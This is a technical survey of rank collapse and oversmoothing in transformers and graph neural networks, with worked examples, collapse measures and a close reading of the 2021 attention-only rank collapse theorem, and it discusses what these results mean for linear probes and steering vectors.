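# Rank collapse, oversmoothing and the flow of concept information through deep transformers

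## How attention mixes tokens, and how concepts are probed and steered

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector of numbers for each token. A stack of layers revises these vectors in turn, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Large models have many layers (GPT-3 has 96). Within a layer, only attention carries information from one token to another, essentially by taking weighted averages.

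If a network averages the same set of vectors often enough, they end up nearly alike, an effect called rank collapse or oversmoothing. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that this happens extremely fast in a network built from attention layers alone. This could be a problem for researchers who probe language models by training small classifiers to detect a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, in the vectors of some layer. It could also affect steering, in which they add vectors of their own to change a model's behaviour. If attention averages the token vectors layer after layer, what happens to the information about the concept, and does the answer help anyone choose the layer at which to probe or steer?

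### One layer, step by step

A transformer represents a text of $n$ tokens as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where each row is a vector called a token representation. The width $d$ runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Before the first layer, each row is the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. Many models also add a code for the token's position.

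An attention head starts by multiplying each row $x_i$ by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. For every pair of tokens the head computes a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

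For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in each row are positive and sum to one. The head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, a weighted average of the values. Models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which sets $A_{ij}$ to zero when token $j$ comes after token $i$.

A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and often only 64 or 128 dimensions wide. An output matrix $W_O$ maps each head's result back to width $d$, and the layer adds the results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the whole head as one product, $A X W_V W_O$ in the present notation. Multiplying by $A$ from the left combines rows, so it mixes tokens. Multiplying by $W_V W_O$ from the right changes each token's vector separately.

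Strictly speaking, only $A$ averages. Multiplying by $A$ cannot increase the largest distance between any two tokens, because every new row is a weighted average of the old ones. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, slightly overstates this by arguing that repeated multiplication by $A$ can only bring token representations closer together, since a particular pair can still move apart. The value and output matrices can also stretch the differences that $A$ has shrunk, so the averaging alone doesn't determine what a full layer does.

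A full layer also has parts that don't mix at all. A residual connection adds the output of attention to the layer's input, so the old vector stays in the sum. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token on its own: it expands the vector to about four times its width, applies a non-linear function, projects the result back and adds it too. Normalisation rescales each row to a standard length. Most recent models normalise just before attention and again just before the MLP, whereas the original design normalised after each addition. With $N$ for normalisation and $h$ for the heads, a recent layer computes

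$$Y = X + \sum_h A_h\, N(X)\, W_{V,h} W_{O,h}, \qquad X_{\text{next}} = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(N(Y)).$$

The vector at one position is a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues named this sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a layer adds persists until a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do cancel earlier contributions.

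### Attention as message passing

Attention closely resembles message passing in graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In message passing, the network computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, combines the messages and uses the result to update the node's representation.

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that a transformer layer works the same way as a graph neural network layer. The tokens are the nodes. The message from token $j$ to token $i$ is $A_{ij} v_j$, the head sums the messages, and the residual connection, normalisation and MLP perform the update. The graph is complete, meaning that an edge joins every pair of tokens. The model computes new edge weights for each input, layer and head, whereas the edges in a molecule are given in advance.

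*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) treats an attention mask as a directed graph, with an edge from $j$ to $i$ if token $i$ may put weight on token $j$. A causal mask removes half of the edges between different tokens, so the first token sends information to all the others but receives none from them, while the last token receives information from all the others. Distance matters much less than in an ordinary graph network, where information from a node three edges away needs three layers to arrive. A transformer can bring in information from any earlier token within one layer.

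Attention is similar enough to averaging on graphs that theorems about graph averaging often carry over with few changes. Transformers are therefore susceptible to the problems that graph networks have when they average too much.

### Measuring collapse

Four measures of collapse recur in the literature, and they can disagree.

Token deviation is what remains of $X$ after one subtracts the vector that all tokens share. Dong and colleagues define it as $\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $x$ is the single vector that makes the remainder smallest. Wu and colleagues use the average token $\bar{x}$ for the shared vector and measure the size of the remainder:

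$$\mu(X) = \lVert X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top \rVert_F$$

The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The best $x$ under this norm is the average, so the two definitions agree. Token deviation is zero exactly when all rows are identical. It doubles if every vector doubles in length, so many comparisons across layers divide it by the norm of $X$ or by the size of the shared part.

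Mean pairwise cosine similarity ignores length and compares only directions:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

It equals one when all tokens point the same way.

The other two measures start from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $X$, which give the strength of the matrix along each of its principal directions. The ordinary rank counts those that are not zero, so a direction of negligible strength counts as much as a dominant one. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, replaced the count with a smooth quantity:

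$$\mathrm{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Effective rank lies between one and the ordinary rank, and reaches the latter only if all non-zero singular values are equal. Matrix entropy uses squared singular values and leaves out the exponential. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, define it as

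$$H(X) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}.$$

A low value means a few directions dominate. The largest share, $p_1$, is also a measure on its own, called anisotropy.

A small case shows how the first two work. Take three tokens in two dimensions:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average token is $(2, 2)$. Subtracting it from each token leaves $(1,-2)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, whose squared lengths are 5, 5 and 2, so the token deviation is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$. The first two tokens are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Each has similarity 0.71 with the third, and the mean over the three pairs is 0.47.

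One step of averaging without a residual connection, in which each token puts weight ½ on itself and ¼ on each of the others, changes the rows to $(2.25, 1.5)$, $(1.5, 2.25)$ and $(2.25, 2.25)$. The average token stays the same, but each token's distance from it shrinks to a quarter of what it was. Token deviation falls to 0.87 and mean cosine similarity rises to 0.96, so the three tokens are now almost alike.

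Rank one is a different matter from identical tokens. Consider

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so $Z$ has rank one, and cosine similarity, effective rank and matrix entropy all indicate complete collapse. But the rows still differ. The token deviation is 2, more than twice that of the averaged matrix, which still has rank two.

| Measure | $X$ | $X$ after averaging | $Z$ |
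|---|---|---|---|
| Token deviation | 3.46 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| Token deviation divided by norm | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Effective rank | 1.93 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Matrix entropy (natural log) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) ranks three notions of collapse from strict to loose: convergence to the same vector, convergence to the same direction, and convergence to rank one. Each implies the next, but not the reverse. For example, if the rows of $Z$ all point in the same direction, flipping the sign of one row keeps the rank at one but makes that row point the opposite way from the others.

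The gap matters less if the next layer begins by scaling every row to the same length, because the three rows of $Z$ then become identical as they enter that layer. Only differences of sign would survive the scaling. The residual stream still holds the unscaled rows.

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a layer's representations with a linear function. A researcher collects a few hundred or thousand inputs with known labels, say true and false statements, runs them through the model and saves one vector $h$ per input at a chosen layer. Training finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ matches the label as often as possible, and the probe's score is its accuracy on fresh inputs. Repeating this at every layer shows how readable the concept is at each depth. The vector $h$ is usually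 the representation of the last token or the average over all tokens. The last token is the natural choice in a model with a causal mask because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, no other position has access to the entire input. Probing is correlational, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, so a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

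A steering vector is meant to change what a model does. The most common way to build one is to average a layer's representations over inputs that show a concept, then subtract the average over inputs that don't: $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. While the model generates text, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at that layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues (2023), who used a single pair of prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who averaged over many pairs. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Turner's version adds the vector at one token position and Rimsky's adds it at every position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Each was the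 representation at the last token of a prompt of the form "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average over 100 unrelated nouns. The vectors had 5,376 dimensions and an average length of 4,664, and most of the experiments added them at layer 37 with a strength of 4.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, in which case the steering vector encodes those differences too. Steering is also sensitive to the strength $\alpha$. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of most tokens, including most of those that belong to the target concept, rises to a peak and then falls. A weak result at some layer might therefore mean only that the strength was wrong for that layer.

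### Differences between tokens and differences between inputs

A collapse measure is computed from the matrix $X$ of one input and measures between-token variation, which is how much the rows of $X$ differ from each other. A probe instead takes one vector from each of many inputs and depends on between-input variation, which is how those vectors differ.

For probes that use averaged tokens, the split is exact. Take $K$ inputs of $n$ tokens each, and let $m_k$ be the average token of input $k$ and $m$ the average over everything. Then the total variation of all token representations divides into two parts:

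$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \lVert x_i^{(k)} - m \rVert^2 \;=\; n\sum_k \lVert m_k - m \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_k \mu\big(X^{(k)}\big)^2$$

Token deviation measures the last term, while a probe on averaged tokens uses only the term before it. The last term can go to zero without the other shrinking. Every token of an input then carries the same vector, but that vector still differs between inputs. Conversely, the tokens within each input can differ substantially even when their averages contain no information about the concept.

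For a probe on the last token, the input vector is the average of all the token vectors plus the last token's deviation from that average. The concept may be encoded in either part. Full collapse would remove the deviation but keep the average, so collapse could hurt the probe only if the concept depended on the deviation.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use matrix entropy to measure both kinds of variation. They compute prompt entropy over the tokens of one prompt, and dataset entropy over many prompts, using one averaged vector for each. They also state a theorem that, under idealised assumptions, prompts with maximally varied tokens should give a higher dataset entropy than prompts whose tokens are all identical. The proof does not establish this because it omits the division by the total in the definition of matrix entropy. In both cases the averaged vectors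 point in uniformly random directions and share a common length, and only that length differs between the cases. The division cancels the length, so the two dataset entropies are equal. At least in this idealised setting, making the tokens within each prompt identical does not reduce the differences between prompts.

Some failures make different inputs hard to tell apart. Lee describes one that Barbero and colleagues reported in 2024. If two long texts differ only in their final token, their last-token representations can become arbitrarily close as the shared part gets longer, because it supplies more and more of what the last position receives. A probe that had to tell the texts apart from the last position would lose its signal, even if the tokens within each text remained distinct. Researchers treat this as a case of over-squashing, in which a representation loses sensitivity to one part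 of the input because too much else has to pass through the same vector.

Steering also concerns differences between inputs. The vector $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ is a difference between two groups of inputs, and the scores that researchers compute from the same data also compare these groups. For example, the separability score in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) rates each layer by how well the two groups separate along the steering direction. Adding the vector at every position leaves token deviation at that layer unchanged, because the average token shifts by $\alpha v$ along with all the others. Mean cosine similarity still approaches one if the added vector is long enough, even though the differences between tokens remain the same.

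## Oversmoothing in graph neural networks

Graph researchers ran into the averaging problem years before anyone looked for it in transformers. A typical task in their field is to sort scientific papers by subject. Each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and a node's starting vector records which words the paper contains. The network sees the labels of a few papers and predicts the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) for such tasks. Its basic layer has no residual connection:

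$$X_{\text{next}} = \sigma(\hat{P} X W)$$

Here $W$ is a learned weight matrix and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{P}$ combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. Its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ if they are neighbours or the same node, and zero otherwise, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one.

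Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, pointed out that multiplying by $\hat{P}$ is a form of Laplacian smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This smoothing explains why GCNs work. In Cora, a standard citation network, papers that cite each other tend to share a subject, so averaging makes the papers within a subject more alike. With 20 labelled papers per class, a one-layer GCN reached 71% accuracy on Cora, compared with 53% for a one-layer network without the graph. With two layers, the GCN reached 80% and the network without the graph 56%.

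Smoothing also explains why more layers might hurt. Li and colleagues proved that repeated smoothing makes the features of all nodes in a connected part of the graph approach a common limit, up to a factor of $\sqrt{d_i}$ in the GCN version, where $d_i$ is the node's degree. They called this oversmoothing. They also ran GCNs of one to five layers on the social network of a karate club with 34 members in two factions. Two layers separated the factions fairly well, but three or more mixed them. The weights were random, though, so this shows what the architecture tends to do before training, which might counteract the mixing.

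### Eigenvalues and the speed of collapse

A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, is enough to show how oversmoothing happens. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 belong to one class, nodes 3 and 4 belong to the other, and each node has a single feature. In each round, every node replaces its feature with the unweighted average of its own feature and its neighbours' features.

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Deviation from the average |
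|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 7 | 13 | 4 | 9.49 |
| 1 | 11.50 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 8.50 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 11.75 | 10.50 | 9.50 | 8.25 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 10.61 | 10.28 | 9.72 | 9.39 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10.13 | 10.06 | 9.94 | 9.87 | 0.20 |

At the start, no threshold separates the classes, because node 3 has a higher value than node 2. After one round, a threshold of 10 separates them by a wide margin. After ten rounds, the same threshold still separates them, but the gap between nodes 2 and 3 is only 0.12, so a little noise would obscure it.

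The averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.73, 0.17 and −0.23. Each belongs to a pattern of values over the nodes that a round of averaging merely rescales. The starting features are a sum of three such patterns:

$$10\,(1,\,1,\,1,\,1) \;+\; 3\,(1,\,0.46,\,-0.46,\,-1) \;+\; 3\,(1,\,-1.46,\,1.46,\,-1)$$

The constant pattern has eigenvalue 1, so it never changes. The pattern that falls steadily from node 1 to node 4 carries the class, and each round multiplies it by 0.73. The zigzag pattern is noise and is multiplied by −0.23. After two rounds, 53% of the class pattern remains but only 5% of the noise. After ten rounds, only 4% of the class pattern remains. The GCN matrix $\hat{P}$ has the same eigenvalues, but the pattern it leaves unchanged is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$ instead of constant.

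In the long run, the speed of oversmoothing depends on $\lambda$, the averaging matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value, leaving out the eigenvalue 1 that is always present. Well-connected graphs have a small $\lambda$, so their nodes become similar quickly. If each node averages over all nodes, including itself, with equal weights, $\lambda$ is zero and a single round makes all nodes identical.

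A real network also has weights and non-linear functions between the rounds. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the argument to cover them. Let $D(X)$ be the distance from $X$ to the nearest matrix whose rows differ only by node degree and connected component. Let $s$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most that a layer's weights can stretch a vector. Then after $l$ layers

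$$D(X^{(l)}) \le (s\lambda)^l \, D(X^{(0)}).$$

In each layer, averaging multiplies the distance by at most $\lambda$, and the weights multiply it by at most $s$. ReLU cannot increase the distance, because the permanent patterns have no negative entries. If $s\lambda$ is below one, the distance therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, and the network loses all information except node degrees and connected components.

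The condition is hard to meet on real graphs. On Cora, the theorem requires $s$ to be below about 1.0036, and below 1 the vectors shrink to zero anyway, so the theorem adds information only when $s$ is between 1 and about 1.0036. Oono and Suzuki had to add random edges to the citation graph to raise the threshold to 1.11. In that denser graph, networks with $s$ above the threshold were more accurate in almost every configuration, and $s$ stayed above the threshold throughout training in a three-layer network. Training therefore seems to avoid, without intervention, the weights that the theorem correctly identifies as harmful.

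### Why some smoothing helps

Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, proved that both effects in the table can occur together, so that some smoothing helps but too much hurts. Each node in his model has a hidden vector that determines its label, and edges are heavier between nodes whose hidden vectors are closer. The learner is given the graph, but its node features are only a lower-dimensional projection of the hidden vectors, so they lack some information. It averages the features over the graph for $k$ rounds, then fits a linear regression to the nodes with known labels. Keriven proved for two cases that, with high probability on a large enough graph, some finite $k$ above zero gives a lower test error than either no smoothing or endless smoothing.

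In the regression case, the hidden vectors vary more in some directions than in others. After $k$ rounds a direction with variance $v$ has a variance of roughly

$$v\,(1 + 1/v)^{-2k}.$$

If the variances are 2 and 0.5, one round of smoothing reduces them to about 0.89 and 0.06, so their ratio grows from 4 to 16. If the label depends on the high-variance direction, smoothing removes noise that the projection had mixed with the signal. If it depends on the low-variance direction, smoothing removes the signal first, and in Keriven's two-dimensional example any smoothing increases the error.

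The classification case has two communities of nodes, each scattered around its own centre. One round roughly halves each node's distance from its centre but barely moves the centres, provided they are far enough apart. The communities therefore tighten before they merge. Keriven saw the same sequence on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer. After 10 rounds, papers with the same label had gathered, and after 500, all the papers had collapsed to a point.

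This result is the closest analogue in graph theory to a best intermediate layer. Fitting a linear model after $k$ rounds is much like training a linear probe at layer $k$, and the result gives a reason why the best $k$ might be neither the first nor the last. But the proof shows only that one round is better than none. The formulas for larger $k$ are approximations that matched simulations well, and the model has no learned weights between rounds. The best $k$ also depends on the label, so it could differ between two concepts in the same graph.

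### Learned attention weights

A GCN fixes its averaging weights in advance, while a graph attention network computes them from the node vectors with a softmax, much as a transformer does. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, proved that graph attention networks can't escape collapse either, at least when their layers have the form $\sigma(PXW)$, where $P$ now holds the attention weights. Some researchers had hoped that these networks could avoid collapse by learning to ignore neighbours from other classes.

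The proof assumes that the products of the weight matrices stay bounded as depth grows, which keeps the node vectors and therefore the attention scores bounded. A softmax over bounded scores gives every edge at least some minimum positive weight $\epsilon$ in every layer. On a connected graph, repeated averaging with these weights brings all nodes to the same vector exponentially fast, though perhaps more slowly than in a GCN. The result also covers transformers, but only those without residual connections. It excludes transformers with a causal mask because Wu and colleagues' graphs are undirected.

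In *ParaFormer*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that dense attention smooths even more than attention on a sparse graph. They trained transformers of one to five layers to classify nodes in two datasets, and both accuracy and the distances between node vectors fell as depth increased. But their theoretical argument compares worst cases, so a dense layer that puts most of its weight on a few well-chosen nodes can still smooth less than a sparse layer that spreads its weight evenly.

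### Residual and initial-input connections

Two remedies for oversmoothing keep earlier vectors in play: the residual connection, as in a transformer, and the initial-input connection, which adds the network's starting vector again at every layer. *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* credits this family of designs to Klicpera and colleagues (2019) and Chen and colleagues (2020). In its simplest form, without weights, an initial-input connection computes

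$$X^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P X^{(k)} + \alpha X^{(0)}.$$

On the four-node path with $\alpha = 0.1$, the features settle at 11.12, 10.04, 9.96 and 8.88, so further rounds do not make them identical.

It is less clear whether a plain residual connection prevents collapse. Oono and Suzuki compared it to a lazy random walk, which sometimes stays in place but eventually converges to the same distribution. On the path, if each node takes half its old value and half the new average, the class pattern is multiplied by 0.86 per round instead of 0.73, so collapse is slower but still certain. If the network adds the two without halving, the class pattern is multiplied by 1.73 per round and the constant pattern by 2. The differences between nodes then grow in absolute terms but shrink relative to the size of the nodes' values.

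Oono and Suzuki doubted that this was a complete explanation, because another group had successfully trained residual graph networks with 56 layers. Learned weights explain the difference, since they can treat the directions of a vector differently. *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (2024) proves that, in networks without non-linear functions, either technique can keep the node vectors from collapsing completely to one dimension. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, measured similarity relative to the size of the vectors and found that residual connections slow or prevent collapse for several broad families of random weights. Yuan and colleagues' remark that theory has proved residual connections ineffective is therefore too strong.

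### Does oversmoothing make deep graph networks fail?

Plain graph networks do get worse with depth, and for years most researchers blamed oversmoothing. Several papers from 2025 dispute this.

Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, attribute oversmoothing to shrinking signals. In a linear GCN layer, backpropagation scales each component of the gradient by an eigenvalue of $\hat{P}$ times a singular value of $W$. The eigenvalues are at most one in absolute value, so averaging makes gradients vanish faster than in an ordinary network. In the forward direction, if every layer contracts and maps zero to zero, all node vectors converge to zero, and the distances between them vanish only for that reason. Arroyo and colleagues countered this with a generalised residual connection, which uses a fixed memory matrix to carry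 most of the previous vector forward. Accuracy on Cora then no longer fell with depth.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, go further and call the effect of averaging marginal. When they removed the averaging step from 128-layer networks, similarity measures still collapsed about as fast as in the full network, while averaging alone produced a much slower decline. They attribute the collapse to the default initial weights in popular graph software, which are too small for ReLU. With residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales features during training, the accuracy of GCNs stayed stable up to 1,024 layers. Preventing the collapse did not make depth useful in general, however, since many datasets still gave their best results at shallow depths.

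Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, object to diagnosing oversmoothing with distance measures, because accuracy depends on whether the classes remain separable. Doubling every weight matrix can turn a collapsing distance measure into an exploding one without changing how well the classes separate. If all nodes in each class collapse to a single point, different for each class, distances shrink but classification becomes easy.

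Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, argue that the sceptics rely on measures that fail to detect oversmoothing. They trained separate GCNs and graph attention networks at eight depths, from 2 to 24 layers, on seven datasets. On Cora, the 24-layer GCN was only 27% as accurate as the 2-layer one. The usual measure, the sum of squared distances between neighbours, tended to rise as accuracy fell. Effective rank fell along with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.91. Rank doesn't depend on scale, so just shrinking the vectors towards zero wouldn't produce this result. Zhang and colleagues also proved that in a linear GCN with random weights, a measure closely related to effective rank almost surely falls to one, whether the vectors grow or shrink.

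Park and colleagues show convincingly that much of what earlier work called oversmoothing was shrinkage. But their results with 1,024-layer networks don't establish why deep networks lose accuracy, because residual connections and normalisation counteract both smoothing and vanishing gradients. Zhang and colleagues show that deep plain networks do end up with low-rank representations, but a correlation across depths doesn't show whether the collapse ruins training or failed training produces the low rank. The safest reading is that averaging reduces the variety of node vectors, and that poor signal propagation probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy.

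### What carries over to transformers

The mathematics of repeated averaging applies directly to transformers, as does Keriven's observation that averaging can remove noise faster than signal. The rate of smoothing does not carry over. In a citation graph, the eigenvalues determine that rate before training begins, but no single $\lambda$ describes a transformer, because its attention weights change with every input. Dense attention allows very fast mixing, but a head can also put nearly all its weight on one token.

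Graph networks also have fewer layers than large language models. According to Lee, they rarely have more than six, and two or three are often enough. Language models have dozens, but they also have residual connections and normalisation in every layer, which kept Park and colleagues' deepest networks working. The failures of plain graph networks are therefore weak evidence about language models.

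For probing, the distinction between tokens and inputs matters most. Node classification compares nodes within one graph, so the classifier can't tell them apart once they become identical. A probe for harmful requests compares prompts, and each prompt behaves like a separate component in Li and colleagues' theorem, with its own limit. The graph results therefore apply most directly to concepts that vary from token to token, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

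## Attention without residual connections: the 2021 rank collapse theorem

A graph convolutional network averages with the same weights in every round, so the differences between nodes shrink by about the same factor each time. A transformer instead computes its attention weights from the vectors it averages. As tokens become more alike, so do their attention weights, and the next layer makes the tokens more alike still. Dong and colleagues proved that this feedback can make a network built from attention alone collapse doubly exponentially, with the differences between tokens shrinking faster from layer to layer.

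The main theorem leaves out residual connections, MLPs and normalisation. No model in use is built this way, but the theorem isolates the effect of attention when nothing counteracts it.

### The bound

With one head per layer, each layer computes $X^{(l+1)} = A^{(l)} X^{(l)} W_V^{(l)}$. After $L$ such layers,

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{3^L}, \qquad c = 4\beta/\sqrt{d_{qk}}.$$

- $r_0$ and $r_L$ are the sizes of the token deviation, $\lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert_{1,\infty}$, before the first layer and after layer $L$.
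- $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
- $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights. In every layer, $\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_1 \lVert W_V \rVert_{1,\infty} \le \beta$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$.
- $\lVert M \rVert_1$ is the largest column sum of a matrix, counting all entries as positive, and $\lVert M \rVert_\infty$ is the largest row sum. $\lVert M \rVert_{1,\infty}$ is the square root of their product.

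The exponents come from applying a one-layer bound $L$ times. One layer takes a deviation of size $r$ to at most $c\,r^3$. After $L$ layers, the initial deviation has exponent $3^L$, and $c$ has exponent $1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{L-1} = (3^L-1)/2$.

Suppose that $c$ is 0.5, as it would be with $\beta = 1$ and queries of length 64. The bound then depends entirely on where the tokens start:

| Layers | Bound, initial deviation 0.5 | Bound, initial deviation 2 |
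|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32 |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 16,384 |

If the deviation starts at 0.5, the tokens are practically identical after three layers. Ordinary exponential decay at the first layer's rate, an eightfold reduction per layer, would leave a deviation of about 0.001, roughly a billion times larger than the one that actually remains.

If the deviation starts at 2, the bound is useless, because it only guarantees a deviation of at most 16,384 after three layers, which is compatible with collapse, no change or growth. The bound shrinks with depth only when $c\,r^2$ is below one, which here requires a starting deviation below about 1.41. More heads make this condition harder to meet, because with $H$ heads per layer the constant becomes $4H\beta/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$ (and $\beta$ now limits $W_V W_O$ instead of $W_V$). Twelve heads would raise $c$ from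 0.5 to 6, and the bound would then grow even from a starting deviation of 0.5.

Models of realistic size are far outside the convergent range. For example, 128 unrelated tokens of width 768, with entries of standard deviation one, as normalisation typically leaves them, have a deviation of about 250 in this norm. With one head and queries of length 64, the bound then shrinks only if $\beta$ is below about 0.00003. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual initialisation for the language model BERT, give a $\beta$ of roughly 5 to 10. If such a network does collapse, the theorem can't fully explain it.

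### Why the rate is cubic

The proof splits every token vector into the shared vector $x$ and the token's own deviation $R_i$. Leaving out bias terms, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ then has four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x^\top W_{QK}\,x + R_i^\top W_{QK}\,x + x^\top W_{QK} R_j + R_i^\top W_{QK} R_j}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

The terms that don't involve $j$ add the same amount to every score in a row, so they don't change the softmax output. The term $x^\top W_{QK} R_j$ does affect the weights, but in the same way for every token $i$. If no other term remained, all tokens would have the same attention weights, compute the same weighted average, and become identical after a single layer.

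Only the term $R_i^\top W_{QK} R_j$ makes one token's attention differ from another's. It is a product of two deviations, so halving all deviations reduces it to a quarter. Softmax turns these small score differences into roughly proportional differences in weight. Each token then averages the values using its own weights. Since the weights sum to one, the shared vector $x$ contributes equally to every average, so the outputs differ only through the deviations $R_j$, which supply a third factor. Halving the input deviations therefore reduces the differences between outputs to about an eighth.

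Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, contrast this cubic rate with the classical theory of averaging. In that theory, the product of many unrelated averaging matrices approaches rank one at an ordinary exponential rate, given enough mixing. The cubic rate appears because the attention matrix depends on the input it multiplies.

A toy case with two tokens shows the rate. The tokens hold one number each, $r$ and $-r$, and all learned weights are one. Each token's attention score is $r^2$ with itself and $-r^2$ with the other, so the layer changes $r$ to $r\tanh(r^2)$, which is close to $r^3$ when $r$ is small. Starting at 0.5, the values go to 0.12, then 0.0018, then 6 × 10⁻⁹. Starting at 2, more than 99.9% of each token's attention weight is on itself, and $r$ is still 1.98 after twelve layers. The tokens would merge eventually,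 but only after far more layers than a realistic model has.

The toy case also shows that the theorem is loose, because tokens can collapse well outside the range in which it guarantees collapse. With a starting value of 0.5, $c$ is 4 and the deviation $r$ in the theorem's norm is 0.71. This makes $c\,r^2$ equal to 2, so the bound grows, yet the tokens collapse almost at once.

Tokens become alike even when the row of weights they share is uneven. If every token puts 90% of its weight on the same token, they all copy nearly the same vector. Attention resists collapse when its weights depend on the query token, as in a head where each token attends to itself or to the one just before it. This requires $R_i^\top W_{QK} R_j$ to be large, and so requires large deviations or large query and key weights.

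The proof also shows that the tokens approach a vector that is approximately the $p$-weighted average of the value vectors, where $p$ is the shared row of weights. This average generally changes with the input, so it can still encode a concept that varies between inputs.

### How solid is the proof?

Later authors have found problems with the details but not with the rate. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, filled in several gaps, including a missing condition. One step of the proof replaces $e^t$, where $t$ is a difference between scores, with the larger number $1 + 2t$, which is valid only for $t$ up to about 1.256. The omission is mostly harmless because, if $\lVert W_V \rVert_{1,\infty}$ is at least 0.4, any input for which the bound shrinks also meets the condition.

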